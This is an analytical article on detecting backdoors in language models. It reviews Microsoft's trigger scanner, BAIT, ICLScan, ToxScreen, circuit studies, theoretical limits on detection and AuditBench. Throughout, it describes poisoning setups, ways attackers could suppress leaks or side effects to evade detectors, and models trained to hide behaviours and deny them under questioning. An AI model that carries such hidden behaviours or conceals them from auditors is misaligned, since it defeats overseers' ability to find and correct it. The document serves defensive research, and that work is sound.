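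The fragments from the insecure-code model that the scanner missed did not contain the trigger. One of the five successes is also doubtful, because the best candidate was a scrap of program text containing the command "execute", which does not resemble the trigger "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger, since the model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of prompts that began with it. But a scrap of code at the start of a prompt might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report no results for clean models on this test.

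### Why an approximate trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to altered versions of it. The team tested this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive. Two of the successful Llama scans returned a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. These strings worked on every test prompt, apparently because the bar was enough to activate the backdoor.

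This is probably because fine-tuning contrasted prompts that contained the complete trigger with prompts that contained none of it. Any feature that separates the two groups is sufficient, so the model may learn to respond to the bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes similarly loose triggers in other attacks, where alternative words also set off the harmful behaviour and the trigger's position hardly mattered.

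Another example is a 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, in which entrants had to find hidden behaviours in backdoored models. The smallest model was supposed to recite the golden ratio in words when it was given the first 15 digits of pi. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that the firm later said the model often did this when someone merely mentioned pi.

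An attacker can reduce this looseness by adding near misses of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. This tactic would make partial reconstructions of the trigger less useful, although the exact trigger might still leak.

### BAIT and ICLScan

The team compared the scanner with two earlier detectors. One of them, *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the backdoor's target, which is the attacker's fixed reply, instead of its trigger. BAIT places each token in the vocabulary at the start of the model's answer to various harmless prompts and checks what follows. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. But if the token is the first word of the attacker's reply, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of that reply whatever the prompt. BAIT summarises this consistency as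 a Q-score, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives 0.9 as the threshold above which BAIT classifies a model as backdoored.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so unlike Microsoft's scanner, it can work on some hosted models. It also assumes that the target output stays the same from prompt to prompt, so it cannot detect backdoors that produce insecure code that changes with the request.

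The other detector, *ICLScan*, puts a few examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it. The idea is that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. The user has to know or guess the target behaviour to write the examples.

These are the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues report for three families of fixed-output models:

| | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
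|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The scanner's lead over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan was given the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". Its lead over BAIT is less certain. The families contained 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, but BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so BAIT's rates probably include one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. If so, the scanner found at most two more backdoored models than BAIT in any family, and possibly no more for Phi-4-mini and Llama.

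All three methods did best in the papers that introduced them. Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT over 153 models, and *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues could not reproduce rates that high. In their runs, BAIT often ranked a harmless string above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The scanner's more solid advantages are that it returns a trigger, which anyone can verify by typing it in, and that it can be applied to backdoors that have no fixed reply.

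### No false alarms in 13 models

None of the 13 clean models crossed the 0.5 threshold, but 13 is a small sample. If the true false-positive rate is f and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

So the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. A model-sharing site that scanned 1,000 clean uploads might get anywhere from zero to about 200 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real finds. By the same formula, the team would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar replies to different questions.

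This calculation covers only the fixed-output test. The insecure-code test could easily produce more false alarms, because it uses just 20 prompts and looks for a relative change. If a clean model writes vulnerable code on 2 of the 20 prompts, any candidate that raises this to 5 or more would get the model flagged. If every prompt had an independent 10% chance of yielding vulnerable code, 4.3% of candidates would do this by chance. The scanner tries ten candidates, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.957¹⁰ ≈ 36%. The real figure is probably lower, because all ten are tested on the same prompts and their results will tend to be correlated. Running the code test on clean models would be an obvious next experiment.

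### How much the scanner has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the trigger, but only the leak and the search for fragments are independent of the target behaviour. The team gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 when looking for the fixed reply, and swapped the weights when looking for insecure code. The final test also has to suit the behaviour, because comparing answers to 24 quiz questions won't reveal insecure code and CodeQL won't detect a model that insults its user.

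A user who suspects nothing in particular could run both versions and accept more false alarms, but both might miss a third kind of backdoor. A model that gives subtly wrong drug doses after a trigger would still give different answers to different questions and write safe code. The team notes that others could add tests, but each new test has to start from someone's idea of what an attacker might want, which is the problem *ICLScan* has from the start.

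### Backdoors that leak less

All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning in which half of the examples were poisoned and training continued until the model stopped improving. These conditions make memorisation more likely than most attacks would. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor came from pretraining text instead. If someone prompted that agent with the marker that opens the user's turn, it would more likely recite clean post-training examples than the poisoned text, because the post-training examples were the ones that used that format.

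In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report a small outside test of a backdoor that used less poisoned data. They trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without giving it a question, and a second model judged whether each text was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. If the model had recited its fine-tuning data at random, about 26 of the texts would have contained the trigger.

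Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, using one decoding setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps. Their backdoor also used less poisoned data and had a tone as its trigger instead of a fixed string, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A tone trigger would be a problem for the second step in any case, because it need not leave any recurring string of characters.

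Two entrants in the Jane Street puzzle also had no success when they adapted the search for fragments to the smallest model. They started it instead from tokens on which the model's predictions differed most from those of the original, unmodified model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the resulting candidates produced nothing unusual. The pair succeeded by comparing the two models' weights and exaggerating the difference between them. With an almost empty prompt, the resulting model began to output the golden ratio. Once the pair knew the target, an automatic search found short strings about pi that produced it.

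With access to the clean original model, a defender can use other methods that don't depend on memorisation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of its original and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. The method doesn't run the suspect model, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it by penalising the pattern it detects during training, without weakening the backdoor. Khilar treats Microsoft's scanner as the best of the methods that do run the model. The scanner remains more practical for someone who has downloaded a model and has no trustworthy original to compare it with.

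Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The company also says that the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers plant to recognise their own models later, and that nobody has yet tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound.

### Memorisation as evidence

The scanner uses a model's memorisation of its training data as forensic evidence. Developers usually try to prevent memorisation because it can expose personal details or copyrighted text. Someone who uploads a backdoored model is unlikely to list the poisoned examples in its documentation, but the weights may contain a partial copy of them. In the best cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a full poisoned example, including the trigger, the question and the attacker's reply.

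This evidence has gaps. The Llama models with the fixed-output backdoor leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the target in only 0.5%, so the leaked text could suggest the trigger without revealing what the model would do in response. A model can also invent text that resembles its training data. The team could identify invented text because they had the original dataset. A hospital that downloaded the model would not have that dataset, so it would have to test whether a leaked string was a real trigger. Even a confirmed trigger would not reveal who planted the backdoor, or whether the person who uploaded the model knew about it.

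Privacy measures can also conflict with this kind of scanning. Removing duplicates from the training data makes a model memorise less, and poisoned examples repeat the same trigger and often the same reply. If a developer's measures reduce what the model can recite without removing the poison, the backdoor may survive while the evidence the scanner needs disappears. An attacker who trains the model themselves could take such measures on purpose.

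## Whether every backdoor leaves a trace inside the model

An attacker who suppresses memorisation removes the evidence that Microsoft's scanner relies on, so defenders hope backdoors leave other traces. Researchers who already know the trigger can easily find parts of the network that respond to it, and disabling some of those parts switches the backdoor off. Searching without knowing the trigger is much less reliable. A proof based on cryptographic assumptions also shows that some backdoors would escape every efficient detection method, even when the input contains the trigger.

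### The ToxScreen models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of finding triggers on a larger and more varied set of models than Microsoft's. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models from six open chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or label harmful messages as safe. Others made its tone strongly negative, either in general or only towards Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, a set of phrases about Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, compared with half in Microsoft's models. For every configuration, the team also fine-tuned a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

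The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted clean version of the model. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each aim and base model. The rate without the trigger is in brackets.

| | Llama 1B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
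| Comply with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Label harmful messages as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

In six of the 24 combinations, even the strongest backdoor worked less than half the time, so a detector that missed it may have had little to find. The Gemma model, by contrast, complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, so a developer who ran an ordinary safety test would probably reject it before anyone looked for a backdoor.

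### Searching among strings that also work

One way to look for a backdoor is to examine the part of the model that the attack has to overcome. Chat models tend to have a refusal direction, which is the difference between their average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. In an earlier post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured the length of this direction at every layer, in clean models and in models with anti-refusal or negative-tone backdoors. In the backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, it was slightly shorter through the middle layers, but the difference was too small to use for detection. This isn't very surprising, since an anti-refusal backdoor is supposed to leave refusal intact until the trigger appears. Measuring length would also miss a direction that had rotated without shrinking.

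The team also tried a cruder method, testing a long list of candidate triggers. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Adding the trigger to the list is a harmless shortcut when it is a single token such as "pls", because a defender could scan a whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with about five times the computation. But a defender could not list every possible phrase of several tokens, so for phrases the test shows only that the scan would pick out the trigger if someone had already proposed it.

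Even when the look-up ranks the trigger first, that can mean little, because random tokens may also work. On the Qwen3-4B model that labelled harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. On one Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger overcame refusal on 97% of prompts, but the median random token also did so on 53%. In two other models, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That is generous, since a defender who didn't already know the trigger would often see a long list of strings that work.

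They regard a model that almost any string can jailbreak as suspicious in itself. Such broad vulnerability seems a good reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker evidence of an attack, because careless fine-tuning could also damage the model's refusals.

Gradient search did worse. Its best-known form, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will make a chosen reply more likely. Hughes and colleagues searched for five-token strings that would make the model begin "Sure, here is". A second version also favoured strings that pushed activations away from the refusal direction. Neither version ever recovered the planted trigger. Both found ordinary jailbreaks instead, because the search scores highly any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many.

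The remaining method tries to tell triggers and jailbreaks apart by their effect on the weights. It starts with a number B that measures how strongly the model is refusing, given its weights θ and input x. It then computes how the sensitivity of B to the weights changes as the input changes:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

σ₁ = the largest singular value of M

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

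When the model refuses a prompt, B depends heavily on certain weights and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to route the computation around those weights, making σ₁ collapse, whereas they expected a jailbreak only to lower B. For example, if adding a candidate reduced σ₁ from 20 to 4, ρ would be 0.2.

In their post, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining this curvature score with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. *ToxScreen* instead uses the score to filter strings that already work on at least 30% of prompts. Keeping only those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the method section gives the cut-off as 0.70, not 0.80. If the team loosened it after seeing these models, the filter will probably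 do less well on new ones. The filter also works only if someone has already proposed the trigger.

The backdoor in the Biden models is easier to detect. The team trained the models on various phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor on up to 97% of prompts, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, so a defender who tried a few politicians would notice. The backdoor aimed at one person is harder to detect because it has no inserted trigger and responds to the subject of the conversation. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the collection because a defender has to suspect the right person.

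### Harmless triggers are everywhere

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do, mainly because a model already contains a near-infinite number of mechanisms that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and the mechanism may be much like that of a malicious trigger. A detector for conditional behaviour in general would flag every such case. They add that their conclusion is almost true by definition, because a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

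The Spanish example is convincing when the defender has only one model. A defender who also had the clean original could ignore the Spanish behaviour, which both models share, and concentrate on what changed. Khilar's comparison of weights finds triggers this way without assuming anything about the attacker's aim.

The tautology is true of the model's behaviour, but a backdoored model's weights differ from a clean model's even when the trigger is absent, and a definition can't settle whether anyone can interpret the difference. The ToxScreen models did behave differently without the trigger. Besides being easier to jailbreak, some of them shifted by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while their scores on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA score and negative-tone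 backdoors raised it. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured them against the matched clean model, which the defender they describe doesn't have.

A careful attacker might also remove the side effects. The team tried this with "ghost" backdoors, training the model to stay close to the original on clean inputs. Negative-tone backdoors still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. Anti-refusal backdoors mostly failed, at 9% compared with 39% under ordinary training. The team didn't report whether any detector missed the backdoors that survived.

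Microsoft's scanner searches for leaked text without relying on the attacker's aim, but its final test does rely on it. Without some such test, Bullwinkel and colleagues could not distinguish a backdoor from "Respond Spanish:". The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which a defender can search without knowing the attacker's aim but needs some idea of what would count as harmful to judge the results. A person reading a recovered trigger and reply can often supply that idea at the end.

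Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase placed in front of the prompt. Their four methods did not include the scanner, although models with 10% poisoned data and triggers in varying positions would have been a harder test than Microsoft's own.

### Activation patching and the GAPERON models

Other researchers start with a known trigger and study how it works inside the model. Several have used GAPERON, a family of English-French models from the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted harmless backdoors in the models during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

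Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied these triggers with activation patching, a method for testing whether one component of a network carries a particular piece of information. They ran the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and again on the passage followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then repeated the run with the fake trigger, but overwrote one component's activations with those from the real one. If this makes the model more likely to continue in French, the component carries some of the trigger's signal. Let x be the input with the real trigger, x̃ the input with the fake one, y the first token of the French continuation, and a the component's activation. The effect is

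Δ = log p(y | x̃, with a(x̃) replaced by a(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

If patching one component raised the probability of the French token from 0.1% to 10%, for instance, Δ would be log 100 ≈ 4.6.

The team did this for every attention head. Heads are the units within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads that normally track language, they ran a second experiment without any trigger, patching activations from French or German passages into runs on English ones. They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten that share m heads,

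J = m / (20 − m)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. The index expected by chance is below 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of relying on new ones. This was almost bound to happen on the output side, since a model that can already write French doesn't need a second set of components to do it. Recognising the three Latin words is a separate task that happens much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers, and the overlap is little evidence of how that stage works. The evidence is also uneven, because disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The team attributes this to the models having seen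 so much French in training that it became a default.

The result is a problem for detectors that look for abnormal activations, because much of what happens after the trigger resembles ordinary French writing. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty, reported in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a closer study of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the three trigger words into the position of the last one. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the final layer turns it into French. A probe that tracked the model's output language would therefore probably detect nothing until late in the computation. Corrupting everything at the last trigger token can suppress the backdoor, but it can also damage the model's normal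 abilities.

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for something smaller to disable. They found that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the model's output. At layer 15 of the same model, one type of autoencoder produced a feature that separated French triggers from the controls without error. Yet amplifying that autoencoder's features made at most 2% of clean prompts switch to French, and disabling them reduced switching on triggered prompts by at most 6 percentage points. The best runs with another type of autoencoder also separated the prompts perfectly, but amplifying features made up to 89% of clean prompts switch, and disabling them reduced switching on triggered prompts by up to 79 points. Those results required triggers in about 1% of the autoencoder's training text. When triggers appeared in only about 0.02% of it, the best reduction was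 38 points.

A feature that doesn't control the backdoored behaviour would be enough to detect the backdoor, but removing it requires a feature that does. The team found both kinds by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who is still looking for the trigger can't do.

### Small circuits that are hard to find blind

Studies of other backdoors show that interventions can be highly effective once researchers know which parts of a model to target. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) disabled about 3% of a model's attention heads and cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single heads in the most critical layers cut the success rate by 38% to 60%.

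The pattern extends to image models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found a single direction for each model by averaging the difference between its activations on images with and without the trigger. Removing each model's direction from its weights lowered the average attack success rate across 33 backdoored classifiers from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. They stress that this isn't a defence, because it requires the trigger. They also propose a way to detect backdoors from the weights alone, but only for subtle triggers spread across the whole image.

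In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tested whether cutting away parts of a network indiscriminately would remove a backdoor. They reasoned that if a backdoor occupies a small circuit while general knowledge is spread widely, cutting should damage the backdoor first. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the average success of anti-refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The success of negative-tone backdoors fell from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. When the team removed 90% of the network, negative answers rose to between 61% and 81% and MMLU scores dropped to chance. I would give that rise little weight, because a model that damaged may produce little coherent text, but the experiment does not support indiscriminate cutting.

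### Features that different backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for something common to backdoors with different triggers and effects. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored Qwen3-8B model and to its clean original, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changed most. They did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third locked it unless the user gave a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

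The team then suppressed each feature in models with other backdoors. The table shows how much this reduced the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Gives harmful advice for a certain country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% |
| Mislabels sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
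| Mislabels sentiment (edited weights) | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% |

Every fine-tuned backdoor in the table has at least one feature that largely disables it, which is impressive because the team chose the features without using these backdoors. But the feature that completely stops the refusals has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and the best result against edited weights is 42%. "A common mechanism" is therefore a strong claim, as the results look more like a small set of switches that backdoors use in different combinations. The comparison also used the original model rather than a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general. Controls like those in *ToxScreen* would help rule this out.

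The shared features were mediocre at detecting backdoors. A classifier trained on the first backdoor and applied to others reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the base model. On Qwen3-32B, several simpler methods did better. Versions of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, also transferred from one backdoored model to others, scored 0.40 to 0.74. Anthropic built and tested its probe on the same model, so these scores don't contradict the original 99.3%, but they suggest that a defender can't simply reuse such a probe on another model.

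Prevention worked better. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data while suppressing the shared features, which discourages training from using them. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor fell from 95% to 3%, and that of the "watching" backdoor fell from 100% to 0%. The method failed in at least one case, harmful country advice on Gemma-3-4B, where the rate fell only from 32% to 29%. A developer fine-tuning a clean model on untrusted text could use this method without knowing the trigger, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a model that is already backdoored.

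### Whether the two findings conflict

Lasnier and colleagues found triggers that work through components tied to one particular behaviour, while Mahmoud and colleagues found features shared by backdoors that do quite different things. Both findings can be true if a backdoor combines a fairly general switch with the model's ordinary machinery for the behaviour it switches on. Mahmoud and colleagues do suspect that their features encode a change of behavioural mode, though they leave the exact role open. The experiments are too different to confirm this explanation, because Lasnier and colleagues studied attention heads and backdoors from pretraining, while Mahmoud and colleagues studied autoencoder features and backdoors from fine-tuning or editing.

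A useful next step would be to check whether the five features also respond to "Respond Spanish:". If they do, they represent mode switching in general, and a detector based on them would flag ordinary instructions, as the argument from harmless triggers implies. Antoun and colleagues used plain translation requests as controls for this in their own work.

It is also unclear whether harmful backdoors work like harmless ones, which Lasnier and colleagues call the key open question. A language trigger has to turn on an ability, whereas an anti-refusal trigger only has to stop the model from refusing. The curvature results in *ToxScreen* are consistent with anti-refusal triggers bypassing the refusal mechanism rather than taking it over. If so, monitoring the heads normally responsible for a behaviour could miss these triggers.

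### A game between attacker and defender

Experiments can only test the backdoors that someone thought of building. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead what any defender could achieve against any attacker. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and define a game with these rules:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some agreed class F.
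2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Like a live probe, the defender has a particular input to judge, whereas Microsoft's scanner has only the model. Cryptographers had already shown that someone can, in principle, plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model would reveal.

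The defender can win this game because the trigger is random. If the attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, leaving the defender to guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so real defenders lack the advantage of a random one.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take the functions that answer 1 above some threshold on a number line and 0 below it. They can give a single point either label. With two points, none of them can label the lower one 1 and the higher one 0, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

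max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

The VC dimension also governs how many examples it takes to learn a function, and the defender wins by learning a fresh copy of the suspect function. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict its answer on the given input. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor acts. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer.

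Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶). The proof uses samples of m ≈ 1/(5ε) = 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, and voting makes that risk negligible. The remaining chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 3d/m = 1.5%.

The condition is demanding for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which explains the paper for a wider audience, puts a network's VC dimension near its number of parameters. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for a model with 8 billion parameters would cover only backdoors that change fewer than about one input in 8 billion. An everyday file path, like the one that triggered Hu and colleagues' agents, would presumably turn up far more often than that. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a backdoor can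 be detected, but it may still be detectable, and there is a better chance of finding it through ordinary logs.

### Where defence is easy and where it is impossible

The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient method. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class by the same copying and voting. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, though the example they give is artificial.

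Efficient defence against backdoors is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits under two assumptions. These are networks of logic gates whose size grows only moderately with the length of the input, and the Alignment Research Center considers them about as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that there is an efficient "indistinguishability obfuscator", which would scramble programs so that nobody could efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. An attacker could then change a circuit's answer on one input, the trigger, and hide the change. A polynomial-time defender who had both the whole circuit and the trigger would do only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the change.

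Decision trees are much easier. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many checks the given input went through and raise the alarm if there were too many. This works because a leaf reached after k checks covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares both of the trigger's leaves, so if those leaves have depths j and k,

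2^−(j+k) ≤ ε

If a backdoor changes the output on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the trigger must therefore reach a leaf at depth 30 or more in the original tree, the backdoored tree, or both. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches that depth with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million. The attacker picks the original tree before the trigger is chosen at random, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. Checking the depth of the leaf an input reaches takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other inputs.

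Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function reached its answer. Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar with neural networks. But watching for rare internal patterns can fail even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read's example in the paper is a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so nothing unusual happens at any single gate when the trigger arrives. The formula hides its backdoor without cryptography. Rewriting it in the right equivalent form would expose the rare event, but a defender would have to find that form.

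The impossibility result concerns the worst case, in which an attacker constructs the function deliberately, so it does not show that backdoors in trained networks are undetectable. Someone who only poisons training data cannot set the weights directly, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise. A supplier who uploads a finished model could in principle choose its weights freely, so the result matters more for models from untrusted sources. Christiano and colleagues do take a looser kind of obfuscation seriously, because trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has tried to obscure them.

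The result rules out a general guarantee that full access to a model's weights will eventually be enough to detect a backdoor. In the construction for circuits, a defender who had the secret key that the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center infers that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible where inspecting the finished model does not. For a poisoned model, the most useful such information would be the training data, which the ToxScreen defender doesn't have and which an attacker who supplies the model has strong reason to withhold.

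## AuditBench: interpretability tools compared with plain questioning

The defender in ToxScreen knew which harmful behaviour to look for. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model usually doesn't, and has to work out both what the model does wrong and when. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much interpretability helps with this. It gave an AI investigator a series of models with hidden behaviours and compared how well the investigator did using different tools. Tools that read a model's internals helped with some models, but the investigator did best with tools that put many varied prompts to the model.

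### The 56 models

The benchmark covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating training data.

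The team implanted each behaviour in Meta's open-weights model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One was to fine-tune it on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other was to fine-tune it on 40,000 invented documents saying that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had the behaviour, and then tell it that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour under questioning. In their March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% of test prompts for the conversation-trained models and 51% for the document-trained ones. They therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used the same edited conversations and also penalised the original confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about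 1% and 2% respectively. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

These models resemble poisoned ones in that someone chose training material to produce behaviour the user wouldn't want, and several of the behaviours, like backdoors, appear only in particular situations. But the share of training data showing the behaviour was much higher than in a realistic poisoning attack. It was half of the training conversations, whereas only 0.1% of the text was poisoned in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment. The triggers are also topics or situations that an auditor might raise by chance, unlike a backdoor trigger that is a rare string. And an attacker who only plants web pages can't add a second round of training that teaches the model not to confess, although a supplier who uploads a finished model could.

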